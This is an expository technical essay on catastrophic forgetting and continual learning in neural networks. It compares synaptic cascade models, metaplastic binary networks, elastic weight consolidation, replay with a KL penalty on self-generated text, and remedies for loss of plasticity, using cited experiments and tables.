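Neuroscientists had met the same problem in the brain's connections. Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, start with a synapse that is either weak or strong. Events that could change it arrive at a rate r, and each one changes it with probability q. Storing one memory in N synapses leaves a trace proportional to qN, which later events erode. The random state of the synapses adds noise proportional to √N. After a time t, the ratio of signal to noise is about

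q√N e^(−qrt)

A high q makes the first factor large but also makes the second shrink quickly. The memory is lost when the ratio reaches 1, at

t = ln(q√N) / (qr)

This time is longest when q = e/√N, which gives a lifetime of √N/(er). But the signal then starts at only e (about 2.7) times the noise, however many synapses there are, so a memory can't be both strong and long-lasting with only one speed.

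The cascade model gives each synapse a range of speeds. A synapse, whether weak or strong, can be at any of n levels, and its chance of switching strength roughly halves from each level to the next. Events that confirm its present strength push it towards the more resistant levels. When it does switch, it starts again at the most changeable level. Neuroscientists use the term metaplasticity for this kind of change in how easily a synapse can change. At any time some synapses are quick and others slow, so the memory trace fades roughly as t^(−¾) instead of exponentially.

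The table applies their formulas to a million synapses with one event every five seconds. The one-speed formulas leave out constant factors, so the comparison is rough.

| Synapse | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| One speed, q = 1 | 1,000 | 35 seconds |
| One speed, q = 0.0027 | 2.7 | 31 minutes |
| Cascade with 12 levels | 200 | 1.6 hours |

Fusi and colleagues give a much longer lifetime of about 14 hours for the power-law case, but they leave out the constant in the formula they later fit to the cascade. Including it cuts the lifetime to about a tenth. They also say in one part of the paper that the lifetime grows as N^⅔, and in another that it grows as √N, the same as for the slow one-speed synapse. It is safer to conclude that a memory in the cascade lasts at least about as long as one in the slow synapse and starts far stronger. Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Complex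 synapses as efficient memory systems*, later designed a synapse that lets the number of storable memories grow almost in proportion to N.

These models store random, unrelated memories, while an artificial network has to find structure that its tasks share, but the idea still carries over. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (Leon, 2026) reports that in 2018 Kaplanis and colleagues made the weights of reinforcement-learning agents change at several speeds, and the agents forgot less when they learned two simple tasks in turn. Leon's network lowers the learning rate of connections that have recently changed a lot. It forgot little over a short sequence of tasks, but it also switched off different branches for each task, which protects old weights too.

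### Letting old evidence fade

Metaplasticity alone doesn't prevent rigidity, since weights that become harder to change with every confirmation may eventually stop changing. Cottart, Ballet and colleagues (2026), in *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, address this problem in networks whose weights are either −1 or +1. Each weight has a score s. At s = 0 both values are equally likely, and the weight becomes more certain as s moves away from zero. Without a limit, evidence accumulates until the weights almost never switch.

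The BiMU method limits the evidence to a memory window of roughly the last N updates. Each update balances fitting the new data, staying close to the previous scores, and returning slightly towards the starting scores. The pull towards the starting scores is scaled by 1/N, so a small N makes old evidence fade quickly and a very large N brings the rigidity back. BiMU also takes smaller steps when new data contradict a weight's current value than when they confirm it, so a weight switches only if the contradiction persists.

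The return towards the starting score is proportional to 1/cosh²(s), which is 1 at s = 0 but only about 0.01 at s = 3. It therefore mainly keeps weights from becoming too certain, and has little effect on those that already are.

Cottart and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 shuffled versions of the handwritten digits, the kind of task Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and saw each example once. BayesBiNN also trains binary weights but has no memory window. MESU applies the window to ordinary weights. SI penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, as EWC does.

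| Method | Weights | Accuracy on a single task | Accuracy on the last 5 of 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Ordinary | 96.0% | 66.6% |
| SI | Ordinary | 95.6% | 74.4% |
| Online EWC | Ordinary | 96.1% | 81.8% |
| MESU | Ordinary | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| BayesBiNN | Binary | 93.2% | 41.1% |
| BiMU | Binary | 94.7% | 90.3% |

After 1,000 tasks, EWC still beats plain training by 15 points. But it falls 14 points short of its score on a single task, while the two methods with a memory window fall short by only about 4. Unlike EWC and SI, those two methods also don't require information about when one task ends and the next begins.

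However, the scores cover only the last five tasks, so they favour methods that forget much earlier tasks. A network that had completely forgotten the first 900 tasks could still get the highest score.

EWC can use a similar window. If we multiply the running total of stiffness by a factor γ below 1 before adding each new task, the total levels off at 1/(1 − γ) times one task's stiffness. With γ = 0.9, it never exceeds ten tasks' worth. In the one-weight example with λF = a, training on each new task then moves the weight at least 1/11 of the way to the best value for that task. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) used γ = 1 for language models, which keeps all the old stiffness, because the aim was to memorise everything. A lower γ suits tasks that go out of date, but weakens the protection of old skills that are still useful but no longer trained.

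## When old and new learning need not compete

Freezing, low learning rates and elastic weight consolidation all protect old knowledge by restricting how the weights move. The selective methods use old data to estimate what to protect, but they don't test the model on old examples during new training. The conflict between old and new learning might therefore come from these restrictions, or from having no protection at all, rather than from learning itself, though researchers disagree about this.

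### Two views of the trade-off

Sanati and colleagues hold that the trade-off is always present in neural networks, even when the training data never change. To measure forgetting, they simulate further training on a model's own predictions, which contain no new information, and calculate how far its predictions shift on average. In a small regression network, they varied the number of weights and the momentum, a setting that carries part of each step into the next. The network learned fastest with a moderate amount of forgetting, adapted slowly with less, and became unstable with more.

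But they also prove that a learner that applies Bayes' rule exactly never forgets in this sense. Such a learner keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights, which includes how tightly past data constrain each one. In their linear example, it made the same final predictions regardless of the order of the four data points. Gradient descent keeps only one value per weight, and its result depended on the order. So weights can change without forgetting if the learner keeps track of how past data constrain them.

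*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) presents a theorem for networks that update their weights task by task while protecting the old values. The weights have a fixed capacity for information about the latest task and earlier ones combined, and stronger protection only shifts the balance towards the earlier tasks. The paper calls this trade-off irremovable, but because the limit applies to the total, old and new learning have to compete only when the weights are nearly full. The paper also treats stored examples as extra memory outside the weights, which partly gets around the limit.

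Marek and colleagues argue that to avoid a conflict between old and new learning, a model needs spare capacity for the new material and a training signal that shows what to keep. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such signal, so the forgetting it causes is poor evidence that a model can't hold both the old knowledge and the new.

### Replay as a signal of what to keep

Replay supplies the signal by adding a second loss to the training objective:

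L_new + λL_replay

L_replay is a loss on old examples, and λ sets how much it counts. In the two-weight network, replay has exactly the same objective as elastic weight consolidation, because the old loss is exactly quadratic. Replay therefore finds the shared solution when the tasks are compatible and only a compromise when they conflict. In a real network the two methods differ, because elastic weight consolidation approximates the old loss around the old weights, while replay computes the loss on old examples at the current weights.

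Marek and colleagues tried two versions of L_replay. One is the ordinary next-token loss on old text. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from those of a frozen copy made before the new training. The KL loss starts at zero and rises only if the predictions change.

The original training text may be enormous, private or unavailable, but a language model can write a substitute. Its training taught it which text is likely, so sampling from its predictions gives text that resembles what it learned from. Write π for the frozen copy and θ for the model in training. For text x that the copy generates,

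KL = E[log p_π(x)] − E[log p_θ(x)]

where E is the average over the generated text. The first term doesn't depend on θ, and the second is the next-token loss on that text. On average, then, training the model on text from its old self has the same effect as directly penalising changes in its predictions. An ordinary image classifier can't do this, because it predicts labels and has no way to produce the images.

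In their smallest test, Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding two three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which drops the thousands digit. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks to replay during training. Accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but the model forgot nothing with it. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 1,000 sometimes need different answers for the same numbers, but the model can tell the tasks apart by labels such as the word "add" at the start of an addition problem.

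The sequence had only four tasks. Small errors could build up over a longer one, since each new copy learned partly from text generated by the copy before it. Sanati and colleagues note that generative models often get worse when they train on their own output.

### A test on an instruction-tuned model

Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Meta, the model's developer, hasn't released the original training data. Generating a substitute is harder with a model tuned for conversation, because it has learned to answer prompts and may not be able to write realistic ones. So they gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text like its early training data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

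Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science, common sense and general knowledge. Penalising the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on replay text prevented almost all of this decline, whether the text came from the model itself or from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model. Training on OLMo's text with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss made the model learn a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its predictions.

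All three tests are multiple-choice, and Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning often does more damage to written answers. The replay text also resembled web pages and documents more than conversations. The experiment therefore does not show whether this kind of replay protects instruction following or the refusal of harmful requests.

### A saturated model still has to choose

Replay can't increase how much a model can store. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. When they trained a model of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, no mixture gave a low loss on both languages.

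They then fine-tuned two English models of this size on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text. One was pretrained on about 120 million tokens (20 per weight) and the other on about 100 billion (17,000 per weight). The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing λ only shifted the balance between the two.

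The comparison favours the first model, which had learned less English and so had less to forget. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues trained models of different sizes to the same English loss, then fine-tuned them towards the same Spanish loss. The larger models forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models still hadn't reached the target after 100 passes through the data.

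Capacity may be only part of the explanation. Long pretraining can also make a model more fragile. Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss, and didn't measure how much information the weights held. The mixture experiment is better evidence of a capacity limit, because those models learned both languages at once and still couldn't do well on both.

Developers do train models this heavily. Small models designed to be cheap to run can be trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a fixed amount of training computation.

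### Why replay allows higher learning rates

Large or noisy steps can move the network's weights to values that fit the new data but perform poorly on the old task. The new-task gradient won't move them back, because the new loss is already low there. With replay, any rise in the old loss creates a gradient that pulls the weights back on later steps.

Replay let Marek and colleagues fine-tune at a high learning rate with little forgetting, but even with replay, lower rates reduced forgetting further.

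### What replay costs

If a fraction ρ of the training examples are replayed from old data, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same amount of new data. That is 1.25 times as many at 20% replay and about 2.9 times as many at 65%. If the number of steps is fixed, old examples take the place of new ones.

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in models with 4 to 35 billion weights. The table shows results for Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 after further training on German text, with its own pretraining data as replay. Before this training, its German loss was 2.478. The last column is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages.

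| Share of old text | Total tokens | German loss | Rise in old-text loss | Fall in test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 billion | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 |
| 17% | 12.5 billion | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 |
| 32% | 12.5 billion | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 |
| 65% | 12.5 billion | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 |
| 65% | 24.8 billion | 1.808 | 0.051 | 3.9 |

Replay of up to 32% reduced the model's learning of German very little. Even at 65%, the model made 88% of the improvement it made without replay, and twice as much training closed most of the gap. Thede and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

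Replay is more efficient when it concentrates on what the model is forgetting. Thede and colleagues scored each old example by how much its loss had risen since training began, and each new one by how much higher its loss was than in a specialist model trained only on the new data. At each step, they trained on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. Replay started at zero and made up 24% of the German run overall. The German loss ended at 1.788, slightly lower than without replay, and test scores fell by 5.0 points. The method requires an extra pass over every candidate, plus the specialist model.

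Replay also needs suitable old data. Alibaba's Qwen team hasn't released the pretraining data for Qwen3.5, so Thede and colleagues used Nemotron's data as a stand-in. With 17% replay, Qwen3.5-9B's loss on the stand-in rose by only 0.035 during training on German, compared with 0.420 without replay. Its test scores still fell by 5.2 points, about half the 10.8 points it lost without replay. A model can therefore lose substantial ability even when its loss on the replay text rises only slightly, especially when that text isn't its original training data.

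Storage costs less than computation. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) put the cost of storing a terabyte at under $25 a month, while renting a machine with eight A100 processors can cost more than $30 an hour. They therefore studied networks that can keep many old examples. As they stored more examples, an image network that learned CIFAR-100 in ten steps forgot less, but it learned new classes more slowly and less well.

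Dilution is part of the reason. If a network keeps every old image and each task is the same size, the tenth task supplies only a tenth of each batch. The network does well on the other nine tenths, so they contribute little gradient and the average step is small. But dilution can't be the only cause, because the training loss fell much faster when Cho and colleagues reset the weights before each task and trained on the same mixture. Something about the trained weights was also slowing learning.

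In smaller amounts, replay can improve new learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. With the right share of general web text mixed in, the models reached a loss that would otherwise have needed up to 1.87 times as much new data. In models with 8 billion weights, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque. Replay helped most when the new material was rare in the pretraining data. When 75% of the new data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

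### Losing the ability to learn with nothing frozen

A network can lose its ability to learn even when none of its weights are frozen or slowed. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, so later tasks were no harder than earlier ones. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network or worse, at every learning rate tried.

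Replay didn't prevent the problem either. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept all the old images in training. At first the network did better than one retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate.

A saturated model can still learn new material by overwriting the old, as Marek and colleagues' heavily trained models did under a weak penalty. But a network that has lost plasticity learns badly even when it is free to overwrite everything. Many of its units become almost inactive, and the rest increasingly duplicate each other. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (Zhu and Jin, 2026) reports a strong correlation between forgetting and this loss of variety across four kinds of network, though it doesn't establish which causes the other.

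Dohare and colleagues prevented this damage with continual backpropagation, which gives a tiny fraction of little-used units new random weights at each step. It kept networks learning for thousands of tasks. A penalty on large weights also worked well in the image tests.

Most of these experiments switch suddenly from one task to the next, which may exaggerate the problem. Liu and Mou (2026) tested this in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, using handwritten digits that got new random labels for every task. With sudden changes, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When they gradually blended the old labels into the new ones, the network kept most of its ability to learn, declining slightly after task 35. In a comparison of step sizes, accuracy stayed near 100% throughout when each change took 50 small steps.

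For text tasks, replacing old examples with new ones a few at a time also preserved plasticity. This amounts to a short period of replay at every change of task.

Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly changing task from one good solution to the next. The proof assumes that each change only stretches or rotates the loss surface slightly, so a solution as good as the last one always exists nearby. With real tasks, such a solution may not exist.

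Gradual change doesn't fully prevent language models from becoming worse at learning. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Every model eventually got worse at this, after at best a period of improvement or stability. Three of the smaller models also got worse when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so that the task never changed.

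Larger models lasted longer. The decline began after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights outside the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. Ten times as many weights therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 6.7. For a billion weights the formula predicts about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this goes well beyond the sizes tested. The measured effects were also small, so they are a much milder problem than the collapse in Dohare and colleagues' image networks.

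### Where freezing or a low rate still makes sense

Restricting the weights remains useful when there is no good source of old examples. Thede and colleagues tested a related restriction by averaging the weights of the original Nemotron model and the one trained only on German. A model 60% of the way to the German one kept 83% of the improvement in German, and its test scores fell by 2.1 points instead of 9.6. Averaging needed no old data and no further training. But the averaged model's loss on old text rose by 0.186, more than with any replay share in the table.

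A low learning rate is also reasonable when the new task needs only small changes. In Lin and colleagues' medical calculations, it reduced new learning so little that replay could hardly have improved it. If training time isn't a concern, a low rate can also be combined with replay, since lower rates reduced forgetting even when replay was used.

Freezing is the safer choice when old outputs must stay exactly the same. Replay covers only a sample of old behaviour, and in the larger models it reduced forgetting without eliminating it. Freezing the whole old network and adding separate weights guarantees identical outputs, as long as the system leaves out the new weights on old tasks. The added weights also give a saturated model more capacity, which replay can't do.
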